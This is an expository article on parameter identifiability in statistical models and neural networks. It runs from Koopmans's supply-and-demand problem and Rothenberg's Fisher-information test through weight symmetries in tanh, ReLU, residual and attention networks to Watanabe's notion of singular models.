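# Identifiability of machine learning models and the interpretation of their parameters

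## What it means for a parameter to be identifiable

A statistical model is identifiable when different values of its parameters always produce different probability distributions for the data. Enough data will then narrow the parameters to one value, which can be interpreted as, say, the slope of a demand curve or the rate at which a disease spreads. If a model is not identifiable, two or more values fit every possible dataset equally well, so collecting more data does not help to choose between them. Economists encountered this problem early in the twentieth century. It also occurs in neural networks, mixture models (which treat the data as a blend of several populations) and most models with hidden variables.

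Identifiability has become more important as people try to work out why trained networks give the outputs they do. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, the mathematician Sumio Watanabe (2024) argues that examining the parameter of an identifiable model can show why it gives a certain output, but that this does not work for a neural network. Whether he is right depends a good deal on which of several meanings of "identifiable" is used.

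### Models, parameters and data

Here, a model is a rule that turns a list w of d adjustable numbers into a probability distribution p(x|w) for the data. The list is called the parameter, and the rule is called the parameter map. In a neural network, the entries of w are the weights and biases.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability w, and ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood of w is the probability that the model gives to those tosses, as a function of w. Here it is w⁷(1 − w)³, which peaks at w = 0.7. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over w that does not depend on the tosses, then multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the result so that it integrates to one, which gives the posterior. With a flat prior, the posterior also peaks at 0.7, and its mean is 2/3.

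The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a model's distribution p(x|w) lies from the true one, q(x). It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x|w)) over data from the true distribution, and it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. If the coin is fair, the divergence at w = 0.7 is ½ log(0.5/0.7) + ½ log(0.5/0.3), or about 0.087. Each toss adds that much, on average, to the difference in log-likelihood between w = 0.5 and w = 0.7. After 100 tosses the average difference is about 8.7, which corresponds to the observed tosses being some 6,000 times more probable under the fair coin. Enough data will therefore rule out every parameter except those with a divergence of exactly zero.

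Watanabe calls a model identifiable if the parameter map is one-to-one. In *A general theory of identification*, Bojinov (2020) reports that statisticians seem to agree on roughly this definition for models with finitely many parameters. The set of all parameters that produce the same distribution is called a fibre, so a model is identifiable when every fibre has one member. The coin model is identifiable because no two values of w give heads the same probability.

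The definition of identifiability does not involve sample size. The economist Tjalling Koopmans insisted on this in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). He supposed that the investigator knows the distribution of the observations exactly, which no finite dataset allows, and asked what would still be unknown.

### Supply and demand

His main example was a market. Each week somebody records the price of a good and the quantity sold, and wants to use these records to recover the demand curve (how much buyers want at each price) and the supply curve (how much sellers offer). According to *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), Philip Wright was apparently the first to see the difficulty, in 1915. He pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand.

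Suppose that the true equations are

quantity = 10 − price + u (demand)
quantity = 2 + price + v (supply)

where u and v are random shifts that average zero. Koopmans imagines a prankster, "taking delight in fraud", who knows the true equations and mixes them. Two-thirds of the demand equation plus one-third of the supply equation gives quantity = 7⅓ − ⅓ price + u′, which the prankster presents as demand. Two-fifths of demand plus three-fifths of supply gives quantity = 5.2 + 0.2 price + v′, which he presents as supply. The false demand curve still slopes down and the false supply curve still slopes up. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair, so no statistical analysis can uncover the fraud.

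The two pairs of equations do, however, predict different effects for an intervention. A tax of 1 per unit lowers the average quantity sold by 0.5 under the true equations and by only 0.125 under the false ones.

Assuming that the shifts u and v are independent rules out this particular alternative, because u′ and v′ are both mixtures of u and v and so move together. But independence alone doesn't make the parameter identifiable. *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), a note in the journal *Econometrics*, finds that the parameter is still not identifiable when the shifts are independent and normally distributed. The model then has six unknowns (two intercepts, two slopes, two variances), but a normal distribution for price and quantity is described by only five numbers (two means, two variances, one covariance).

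A variable that enters one equation but not the other does help. Suppose rainfall enters the supply equation but not the demand equation. Any false demand equation made by mixing in the supply equation would then contain rainfall, which the model forbids. The demand equation is therefore identifiable, provided that rainfall actually affects supply, but the supply equation is still not identifiable. For cases like this, Koopmans defined identifiability separately for each parameter. A parameter is identifiable if it has the same value in every structure that produces the same distribution.

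### A duplicated column

A simpler failure turns up in ordinary regression. Somebody wants to predict house prices from floor area, and the spreadsheet lists floor area twice. The model is

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise

with x₁ = x₂ in every row. The prediction is then (β₁ + β₂)x₁, and only the sum of the two coefficients affects it. If the sum is 3, then (3, 0), (1, 2) and (100, −97) all fit equally well, and the fibre is the whole line β₁ + β₂ = 3.

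Software will usually return an answer anyway. A program that drops redundant columns gives (3, 0), and one that picks the smallest coefficients gives (1.5, 1.5). These answers reflect the software's conventions, so the 0 in the first is not evidence that the second column has no effect.

The sum is an identified quantity, meaning a function of the parameters that takes one value on each fibre. That is, g is identified if g(w₁) = g(w₂) whenever p(x|w₁) = p(x|w₂) for all x. Data can in principle determine such a quantity even where they cannot determine the parameter. Neither β₁ nor its sign is an identified quantity. In a less obvious example from Koopmans, demand depends on this year's income and last year's, and supply depends on neither. The two income coefficients are not separately identifiable, but their ratio is, so the records can determine the relative importance of present and past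 income.

Whether a quantity is identified also depends on which inputs occur. As long as the two columns agree, the regression's predictions are identified. If a clerk later corrects one column and a house has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the prediction is β₁ + 2β₂, or 3 + β₂, which the old data do not constrain.

### A network with two parameters

About the smallest possible neural network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output:

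y = a·tanh(bx) + noise

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve through the origin that levels off at −1 and 1. The number b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a stretches or flips it. Let the noise be normal with variance 1 and the inputs x be spread over an interval around zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then half the average squared difference between the true curve and the model's curve, so a parameter fits perfectly only if the two curves coincide.

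Suppose first that the true function is 0.5·tanh(2x). Near zero, a·tanh(bx) expands as abx − ab³x³/3 + …, and matching the first two terms to the true curve requires ab = 1 and ab³ = 4. Dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = 4, so only (a, b) = (0.5, 2) and (a, b) = (−0.5, −2) fit. Both pairs give the same curve because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two sign changes cancel.

Now let the true function be zero, so that y is pure noise. The model a·tanh(bx) then fits perfectly whenever a = 0 or b = 0. If a = 0, b has no effect on the output and can take any value, and the same is true of a if b = 0. The fibre, which was two isolated points before, is now the pair of lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin.

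Identifiability also depends on the inputs. If every x in the data were 1, any pair (a, b) with a·tanh(b) ≈ 0.482 would match 0.5·tanh(2x) on the data, and the solutions would form two curves instead of two points.

### Kinds of identifiability

Lewbel counts more than two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone. Only a few of them are needed for neural networks, and the tanh model shows how they differ.

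Global identifiability means that the one-to-one condition holds over the whole parameter space. The tanh model fails this condition at every point, because any point (a, b) other than (0, 0) gives the same function as (−a, −b), and (0, 0) gives the same function as every other point on either axis.

A parameter is locally identifiable if some neighbourhood around it contains no other parameter that produces the same distribution. The parameter (0.5, 2) is locally identifiable because its only equivalent lies more than four units away, but (0, 3) is not, because nearby parameters such as (0, 3.001) give the same flat line.

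The remaining ambiguity often comes from symmetries, which are changes of parameters that leave the model's function unchanged, such as flipping both signs in the tanh model or swapping two hidden neurons in a larger network. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) calls parameters identifiable up to a group of symmetries if a symmetry in the group relates any two members of the same fibre. This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. In the tanh model, requiring a > 0 safely removes it. Economists remove it with a normalization, for instance by fixing the length of a coefficient vector at one when the data determine only its direction. Lewbel warns that a normalization is harmless only if nothing of interest depends on it. If the scale is the number of dollars people would pay for a product, fixing it arbitrarily gives wrong answers.

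The phrase "on every fibre" makes the definition strict. Flipping signs maps (0.5, 2) to its twin but cannot map (0, 3) to (0, 4), so the tanh model is not identifiable up to sign. It is *generically* identifiable up to sign, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume. Here they all lie on the two axes, which have no area. Similarly, almost every structure in Koopmans's market is identifiable once consumers' income enters the demand equation and rainfall enters the supply equation. The exceptions are those in which one of the two effects is exactly zero. For a common type of network, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves the weaker result that some open region of parameters, not necessarily almost all of them, is identifiable up to an equivalence.

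Generic identifiability results may not apply to a fitted model, because fitting does not pick parameters at random from the whole space. For example, when the true function is zero, all of the best parameters of the tanh model lie in the exceptional set, which the generic result does not cover.

Set identification, also known as partial identification, means finding which values of a parameter remain possible, even if there is more than one. Lewbel's identified set is the set of all values equivalent to the true one. When the parameter is the whole of w, this set is the fibre. For a single quantity, it may be an interval. If 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of those say yes, then the share of yes in the whole population lies between 48% and 68%, depending on what the other 20% would have said. Surveying more people at the same response rate would not narrow the interval, but the interval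 still rules out many values.

### Rothenberg's test

Comparing all pairs of parameters is hopeless in most models. A local test needs only derivatives at one point, which it collects in the Fisher information matrix. The entry in row j and column k is

Iⱼₖ(w) = E[ ∂log p(x|w)/∂wⱼ · ∂log p(x|w)/∂wₖ ]

where E is the average over data from p(x|w). The matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as each parameter moves slightly. If w moves a small distance δ in a direction v, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old distribution to the new one is about ½δ²·vᵀI(w)v. When the matrix is not invertible, some direction v makes vᵀI(w)v zero, and small moves that way are indistinguishable "to second order", as *Identifiability and Information-Based Inference for Epidemic Transmission Models Under Partial Observation* (2026) puts it.

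Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak regularity conditions a parameter is locally identifiable if and only if this matrix is invertible. A 2022 note of the same title lists the conditions. The parameter space must be an open set, and the same data values must be possible under every parameter. The log-density must have continuous derivatives in w, and the entries of the matrix must be finite and continuous. The rank of the matrix (the number of independent directions in which the distribution changes) must be constant in a neighbourhood of the parameter.

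Only the converse half of the theorem needs the constant-rank condition. If the matrix is invertible at w, the divergence rises in every direction, so no nearby parameter can give the same distribution. *Multi-Threshold Sampling* (2026), a paper on estimation from recorded threshold crossings, points out that this half holds without constant rank. For the converse, if the rank equals some r below d throughout a neighbourhood, the directions without effect join up into a surface of dimension d − r on which the distribution stays the same. If the rank drops only at a single point, there may be no such surface.

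In the regression with the duplicated column, all four entries of the matrix are equal, so its rank is 1 everywhere. The theorem therefore applies, and the surface has dimension 2 − 1 = 1. The surface is the line β₁ + β₂ = 3.

The 2022 note has an example where the condition fails. Let y be normal with mean θ² and variance 1. The Fisher information is 4θ², which vanishes at θ = 0. Yet θ = 0 is identifiable, even globally, because no other θ gives a mean of zero, so a singular information matrix doesn't prove that a parameter is non-identifiable. At θ = 1 the information is 4 and the parameter is locally identifiable, but θ = −1 gives the same distribution, so an invertible matrix doesn't prove that a parameter is globally identifiable. *Cramér-Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation* (2017) makes the same point for signals known only up to a sign.

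For the tanh model, the matrix consists of averages, over the inputs, of products of the curve's derivatives with respect to a and b, which are tanh(bx) and a·x·(1 − tanh²(bx)). Away from the axes, neither derivative is a multiple of the other, so the matrix is invertible and Rothenberg's theorem correctly gives local identifiability at (0.5, 2). The derivative with respect to b vanishes if a = 0, and the derivative with respect to a vanishes if b = 0, so the matrix is singular on both axes. Because it is singular only there, its rank is not constant around any point on the axes, and the theorem does not apply. The parameters on the axes are non-identifiable, but showing this requires looking at the function itself. The same difficulty is more widespread in larger networks. According to *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025), their Fisher matrix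 is singular for a wide range of parameters.

Global results are less common. Rothenberg (1971) gives one for models where each parameter is the expected value of a known function of the data. The coin model is one example, since w is the expected share of heads.

### Too little data

Everything so far concerns structural identifiability, or whether unlimited data would leave a single possible value for a parameter. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) note in *identification* that without this property, no estimator of the parameter can be consistent, that is, sure to approach the true value as data accumulate. Practical identifiability concerns the data at hand, which can determine a structurally identifiable parameter very poorly.

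The two columns of floor area might instead come from two surveyors whose measurements differ slightly. In units where floor area has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between their measurements has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the noise in y has a standard deviation of 1. The columns are no longer identical, so the structural problem is gone. But with 100 houses, the standard error of β₂ is about 10, compared with 0.1 for the sum β₁ + β₂. Reducing the standard error of β₂ to 0.1 takes a million houses. Economists use the term "weak identification" for a related situation in which the usual formulas for the standard error also become unreliable. Lewbel stresses that weak identification is a matter of degree and depends on sample size, so a parameter can be weakly identified with 100 observations and strongly identified with 1,000.

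A singular Fisher matrix makes estimation slow even where the parameter is identifiable. In the model with mean θ², 10,000 observations are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.01. If θ is zero, they are enough to estimate θ only to within about 0.1, because the error in θ is the square root of the error in the mean. Estimating θ to within 0.01 takes around 100 million observations.

The parameter of the tanh model can also be hard to identify in practice. Suppose the true function is 0.01·tanh(2x). The parameter is still identifiable up to sign in theory, but the true curve stays within 0.01 of the flat line. Its divergence from the flat line is therefore below ½ × 0.01², and after 10,000 observations its expected advantage in log-likelihood is still under 0.5. At that sample size, the data provide little evidence for the two correct parameters over any point on the two axes.

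## Different weights that compute the same function

The tanh model in the previous section has one hidden neuron, and unless its function is flat, exactly two parameter settings compute that function. Larger networks have far more equivalent settings, and most of the known ones come from a few operations on the weights that can be done by hand. Each hidden neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. Its outgoing weights determine how much the result contributes to the next layer.

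### Reordering neurons and flipping signs

This network has one input and two hidden neurons:

y = 3·tanh(2x + 1) − 5·tanh(4x)

Swapping the two neurons changes the list of incoming weights from (2, 4) to (4, 2) and reorders the biases and outgoing weights to match, but the sum stays the same. A layer of m neurons has m! such orderings. A permutation changes only the neurons' labels, so there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one network to behave like neuron 17 in another that was trained separately.

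The signs are ambiguous too, as they were with one neuron, since the first term can be written as −3·tanh(−2x − 1). Each neuron's signs can be flipped independently, so a layer of m neurons has 2ᵐ·m! equivalent versions, provided that no neuron is redundant. For m = 10 this is 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion. We can tell that this neuron's contribution rises with x from the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, which is 6 in both versions, but not from the incoming weight alone, which can be 2 or −2.

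Héctor Sussmann (1992), in *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map*, was the first to prove that an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer has no equivalents of the same size beyond the 2ᵐ·m! above. He called a network reducible if some neuron has no effect on the output, some neuron is constant, or two neurons compute the same thing up to sign. He also showed that no smaller network computes the same function as an irreducible one. Charles Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the uniqueness result to several hidden layers, under some conditions on the weights. His proof uses complex numbers as inputs. The function tanh becomes infinite at certain complex values, and the pattern of these points determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and then the weights. *Symmetry in Neural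 Network Parameter Spaces* lists similar results for recurrent tanh networks and several other activation functions.

### Spare neurons

Reducible networks behave very differently. Suppose that the true function is 0.5·tanh(2x), as in the previous section, but somebody fits it with two hidden neurons:

y = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x)

One neuron is enough to compute this function. If a₁ = 0.5, b₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0, the second neuron contributes nothing to the output, so b₂ can take any value. If instead b₁ = b₂ = 2, both neurons compute the same thing, so a₁ and a₂ can take any values that sum to 0.5, just as with the duplicated column of floor areas.

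These continuous families are connected. If the first neuron computes the whole function and a₂ = 0, moving b₂ to −2 has no effect. The function is then (a₁ − a₂)·tanh(2x), which stays the same as a₁ falls from 0.5 to 0 and a₂ falls by equal amounts from 0 to −0.5. The second neuron now computes the whole function, using the first neuron's original weights with both signs reversed. Şimşek and colleagues (2021) proved a general version, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* recounts. The equivalent weight settings of an irreducible tanh network are isolated points, and adding one neuron per layer is enough to join them all into a single connected set.

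This is worse for interpretation than a permutation or a sign flip, because it leaves the role of a weight undetermined. It is equally accurate to say that the first neuron in the fitted network computes the function and the second is idle, that the second computes it and the first is idle, or that each contributes half.

### Rescaling

Many networks use the activation function relu(z) = max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and leaves positive z unchanged. It has a continuous redundancy even when no neuron is spare:

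3·relu(2x) = relu(6x) = 0.01·relu(600x)

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged. The size of a single weight is therefore arbitrary. A rule that deletes every weight below 0.1 would remove this neuron in the third version but not in the first two. Rescaling doesn't change the product of the incoming and outgoing weights, which is 6 in every version, or the point where the neuron switches on, which is x = 2 for relu(2x − 4).

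A negative factor doesn't work for a single neuron, since relu(−z) is not −relu(z). Several neurons together can sometimes flip, however:

relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) + relu(−x₁ − x₂) = relu(−x₁) + relu(−x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂)

This works because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z and the three sums inside the brackets on the left add up to zero. Almost any small change to the weights breaks the equality. For one hidden layer, Petzka and colleagues (2020) showed that generic weights have no equivalents beyond reorderings and positive rescalings, as *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports.

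The weights in the last layer of a classifier can also change without changing its output. The softmax function turns the layer's scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3x for "cat" and x for "dog" give the same probabilities as 2x and 0, or as 0 and −2x. The weight from x to "cat" can therefore be 3, 2 or 0, and one can interpret it only by comparing it with the weight from x to "dog".

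Training does select one of these equivalents, but partly on the basis of where it started. Take a·relu(bx) with b > 0 and let training follow the gradient in infinitely small steps. The loss depends on a and b only through their product, so a changes in proportion to b, and b changes in proportion to a. As a result a² and b² always grow or shrink by the same amount, and a² − b² keeps its initial value. If the true function is 6·relu(x), a start with a and b equal and close to zero leads to about 2.45 for each. A start at a = 0 and b = 5 leads to about 1.17 and 5.13. (Finite steps and penalties on large weights make the conserved quantity drift.)

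Not every continuous symmetry adds an independent conserved quantity. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, describe a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no activation function. It has four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conserved quantities. The remaining symmetry is a rotation of the hidden layer.

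### Recovering a deep ReLU network from its creases

For ReLU networks with several hidden layers, it is much harder to determine whether reorderings and rescalings are the only weight changes that preserve the function. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Moritz Grillo and Guido Montúfar answer this question for part of the parameter space, with a proof that uses the geometry of the function.

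A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, whose pieces meet at creases where some neuron switches on or off. With two inputs, a first-layer neuron's crease is a straight line. A second-layer neuron takes its inputs from the first layer, so its crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease. Suppose one first-layer neuron computes relu(x₁), and a second-layer neuron is on wherever x₂ > relu(x₁). The first neuron's crease is the vertical line x₁ = 0. The second neuron's crease is horizontal to the left of that line and climbs at 45 degrees to the right of it. Because only the second neuron's crease bends where the two cross, one can tell from the function alone which crease comes from the earlier layer.

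Rolnick and Kording (2020) had used this to reconstruct networks from their outputs. Their method needs every crease to be visible in the output, and every neuron's crease to cross the creases of all neurons in the adjacent layers. But as Grillo and Montúfar point out, the method proves uniqueness only among networks that meet these conditions. A network that violates them might still compute the same function.

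To close this gap, Grillo and Montúfar first build a graph of which creases bend along which others. For generic parameters, this graph depends only on the function, so any other generic network that computes the same function has the same pattern of crossings, and the reconstruction applies to it too.

Next they build a network that meets the conditions, one layer at a time. Within a bounded region, the creases of each layer are nearly parallel and never meet, while the next layer's creases cut across all of them. At every input in the region, each layer also has at least one active neuron, because a layer that is entirely off would hide the earlier layers' creases. These properties still hold after small changes to the weights, so the construction gives an open set of parameters rather than a single example.

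The remaining equivalents are not generic, and the functions they can compute form a set of lower dimension, so they cannot account for the whole open set. Grillo and Montúfar exclude those functions and are left with an open set in which each parameter is identifiable among all parameters, up to reordering and positive rescaling.

The theorem covers every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two neurons. Earlier results of this kind required that layers never widen, or that hidden layers be at least as wide as the input. The word "most" in the title refers to these architectures and not to parameters. An open set has positive volume but could be a tiny part of the space, and Grillo and Montúfar leave its share as an open question. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* describes experiments by Grigsby and colleagues (2023) in which wider random networks were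 more likely to be free of further redundancies and deeper ones were less likely.

Hidden layers with a single neuron are an obstacle to the method. Everything after such a layer depends on one number, so creases from later layers cannot cross each other. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some of these architectures have no identifiable parameters, though they call this somewhat speculative.

The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. To find it, one tabulates how the output at many inputs responds to each parameter and takes the highest rank this table can reach. For the architectures in the theorem, it equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has an arbitrary scale. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output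 has 13 parameters, made up of 6 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and 1 output bias, so its functional dimension is 10.

Outside the generic case, the function may not even determine which layer does what. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂))

whose creases are three rays from the point (1, 0). They list three sets of weights that compute it. In each set a different ray comes from the first layer, and the other two come from the second.

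### Redundancy without spare neurons

Sussmann's theorem shows that spare neurons are the only source of continuous redundancy in a tanh network with one hidden layer, so removing them eliminates it. Grillo and Montúfar prove that removing spare neurons is not always enough for deep ReLU networks. If a network has at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the last hidden layer, there is an open set of parameters where no neuron can be removed but continuous redundancy beyond rescaling remains. The same architectures also have open sets of identifiable parameters.

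The redundancy comes from neurons that never switch off. Let h₁ and h₂ be the outputs of one ReLU layer, which are never negative, and let the next layer contain

u = relu(2h₁ + h₂ + 1)
v = relu(h₁ + 3h₂ + 1)

Both sums are always positive, so relu has no effect on them. Suppose u feeds one output and v feeds another. We can replace u with relu(2.1h₁ + 1.3h₂ + 1.1), which equals u + 0.1v, and correct the first output by subtracting 0.1v. The factor 0.1 could be any small number. Neither neuron is redundant, because the two outputs need different combinations of h₁ and h₂, but the function doesn't determine which combination each neuron computes.

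Even one such neuron creates a continuous family, because its bias can trade off against the bias of the output:

2·relu(h₁ + h₂ + 1) + 5 = 2·relu(h₁ + h₂ + 2) + 3

Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out when redundancies of this sort occur in networks with two hidden layers, which they call three-layer networks because they count the output layer. Their description is complete only for generic weights and a first hidden layer no wider than the input. In that case, the signs of the second hidden layer's weights and biases determine whether a parameter is identifiable. It is non-identifiable if the weights and bias of some neuron in that layer are all negative, which makes the neuron dead, or all positive, which makes it always on.

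The remaining, less obvious case occurs when every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all the other weights and biases in that layer are negative. Suppose h₁ = relu(x₁) and h₂ = relu(x₂), and the second layer consists of relu(h₁ − h₂ − 1). This neuron stays off until x₁ passes 1, so the first neuron's kink at x₁ = 0 doesn't affect the output. Replacing relu(x₁) with relu(x₁ + 0.5), and the later bias of −1 with −1.5, leaves the function unchanged. With a matching change to the later bias, the first neuron could switch on at any value of x₁ up to 1. It would therefore be a mistake to interpret the neuron as a detector for positive x₁, because its threshold of 0 is an accident of training.

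Because the test depends only on signs, it can be used to estimate how common identifiable parameters are. Gegenfurtner and colleagues bound the identifiable share for weights drawn at random from a ball around zero. It is between 37.5% and about 77% with two neurons in each hidden layer, and between about 99.0% and 99.5% with ten. So most parameters in this family of architectures are identifiable once the layers are reasonably wide. However, training could favour sign patterns that are rare among random weights.

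Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks with three hidden layers that are not identifiable, even though each pair of consecutive layers is. Checking a deeper network one pair of layers at a time would therefore not be enough to show that it is identifiable.

### Skip connections

Most large networks now contain skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. In the simplest case, a block turns x into x + σ(Wx + b), where σ is the activation function. In an ordinary layer, one can reorder the neurons and undo the change in the next layer. With a skip connection, each neuron's output is added to the entry of x in the same position, so reordering the neurons would change the sum.

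Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, prove that skip connections can remove the ambiguity altogether. They study networks of such blocks, all of the same width, with a polynomial σ. If the polynomial has degree at least five and generic coefficients, a generic parameter is the only one that produces its function, which rules out even reorderings, sign changes and rescalings. The bound of five does not depend on depth or width. The recent result they cite for networks without skip connections or biases requires a degree of at least 10d² − 9d + 4 at width d (914 at width 10), and it still leaves the ambiguity from reorderings.

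Special polynomial activations retain some symmetry. If σ(z) = z⁴, flipping the signs of all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias still leaves its output unchanged, because (−z)⁴ = z⁴. Non-generic parameters can leave more ambiguity. Dahlgren and colleagues give a network with two blocks and σ(z) = z² whose function depends on a weight α in the first block and a weight β in the second only through α² + β². If that sum is 25, the weights could be 3 and 4, 5 and 0, or 0 and 5, so either block alone can compute the function.

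It is unclear how far this result carries over to practical networks. Polynomials can approximate any continuous activation function on a bounded region, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour but not a proof. The result also depends on the simple form of the block. A block in a typical language model has two weight matrices with a layer of neurons between them, x + W₂σ(W₁x), and reordering these neurons with their weights still leaves the function unchanged.

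### Attention

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each position in a text take in information from other positions. Each attention layer has several heads. A head computes two lists of numbers, a query from one position and a key from another. It multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products to get a score, which determines how much information the first position takes from the second. Two other matrices, the value and output weights, determine what information it takes.

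Reordering the attention heads in a layer, like reordering neurons, doesn't change the function the model computes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that this only reorders the terms of a sum. A layer with 32 heads has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orderings.

The weights inside each head can vary much more freely. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (3, 1) give a score of 6 + 1 = 7. Adding the query's first entry to its second gives (2, 3), and subtracting the key's second entry from its first gives (2, 1). The score is still 4 + 3 = 7. More generally, multiplying all queries by any invertible matrix and all keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every score the same. This change can be made in the query and key weights, so a head whose queries have D entries has D² independent directions in which its weights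 can change without affecting the scores. For D = 128, a common size, this is 16,384. The scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so a single query weight can take any value.

Whether the matrix M cancels depends on how the model encodes position. Older transformers add a position signal to the input before the attention layer, so M still cancels. Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position in the text. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions. Suppose the distance in the example corresponds to a quarter turn of the key. The original key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and its score with the query (2, 1) is 1. The altered key (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2), and its score with the query (2, 3) is 4. The two versions gave the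 same score at distance zero but give different scores here, so they are no longer equivalent.

The matrices that still leave the function unchanged are those that give the same result whether one applies them before or after the rotation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives them. If every pair rotates at a different speed, one can only turn each pair by a fixed angle and scale it by a fixed factor, with the keys scaled by the inverse factor. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or D in total, so a head with D = 128 has 128 free dimensions instead of 16,384. If two pairs rotate at the same speed, they can mix, which raises their combined freedom from 4 dimensions to 8. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that these changes, together with reorderings of the heads and changes to the value and output weights, make up the full symmetry of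 an attention layer with RoPE.

Many models also let several heads share one set of keys. Changing the shared keys then requires a matching change to every query in the group, so the heads can't change independently. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) combines the two restrictions. With 32 heads in 8 groups and D = 128, the query and key weights of a layer have 8 × 128 = 1,024 free directions, compared with 32 × 128² = 524,288 in the original design. For this kind of attention without RoPE, Nguyen and Montúfar show that if certain matrices have full rank and the heads are distinct, all equivalent weights are related by invertible matrices shared within each group, apart from reorderings.

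RoPE therefore makes it meaningful to ask how strongly a head uses a particular pair of entries, and with it a particular speed of rotation. Individual weights are still arbitrary, since any rotation within the pair changes them but not the function. RoPE acts only on queries and keys, so an arbitrary invertible matrix and its inverse can still be inserted between the value and output weights.

Simple rescaling remains possible throughout a transformer, including in the feed-forward layers of Llama-style models, where one matrix can grow as another shrinks. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rescaling can change a ranking of heads by gradient size, even though the model computes exactly the same function. The gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. If a head's query weights grow tenfold and its key weights shrink tenfold,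 its query gradient shrinks tenfold and its key gradient grows tenfold.

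## Singular models and why merging equivalent parameters does not repair them

We can treat all the sets of weights that compute the same function as one. This works well for most of the symmetries in the previous section. We can list the hidden neurons in a fixed order, require a tanh neuron's outgoing weight to be positive, or fix the scale of each ReLU neuron, and lose nothing of interest. Merging works much less well at functions like the flat line in the tanh model, where it reduces whole lines of parameters to one point. Models with such points are called singular, though the term is used for several different properties.

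### Properties that can come apart

Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds its minimum. The optimal set W₀ consists of the parameters at which K is zero. If the model can match the truth, K(w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model.

Watanabe calls a true distribution regular for a model if W₀ contains a single parameter and the Hessian of K (its matrix of second derivatives) is positive definite there, so that K curves upwards in every direction. Otherwise, the true distribution is singular for the model. When the model can match the true distribution, the Hessian at a best parameter equals the Fisher information matrix.

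A model can therefore be singular because its parameter map is not one-to-one, or because its Fisher matrix is not invertible. The optimal set may also have singular points of its own, such as crossings or cusps, where it is not a smooth curve or surface. These properties do not always occur together:

| Model and truth | Parameter map one-to-one? | Fisher matrix invertible on W₀? | Optimal set W₀ |
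|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, truly fair | yes | yes | one point |
| Normal with mean θ³, true mean 0 | yes | no | one point |
| a·tanh(bx), true function 0.5·tanh(2x) | no | yes | two points |
| Duplicated column, true sum 3 | no | no | a line |
| a·tanh(bx), true function zero | no | no | two crossing lines |

Of these models, only the coin model is regular. The model with mean θ³ is both identifiable and singular. It is identifiable because every real number has exactly one real cube root, and singular because its Fisher information, 9θ⁴, is zero at θ = 0. The tanh model with true function 0.5·tanh(2x) counts as singular only because it has two best parameters, and requiring a > 0 makes it regular. Replacing the regression's two coefficients with their sum makes it regular too.

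Only the last row has an optimal set with a singular point. If the model can match the true distribution, such a point implies the other two failures. Other optimal parameters lie arbitrarily close to it and give the same distribution, so the Fisher matrix at that point cannot be invertible.

Papers also define these terms differently. Watanabe's 2024 review treats identifiability as a property of the model alone, and regularity as a property of the model and the truth together. His *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (1999) instead calls a model identifiable if its set of true parameters is a single point, so identifiability depends on the truth. By that definition, the normal model with mean θ² is identifiable if the true mean is 0 but not if it is 1. By the 2024 definition, it is non-identifiable in both cases. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*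 (Watanabe, 2022) also applies "singular" to models themselves.

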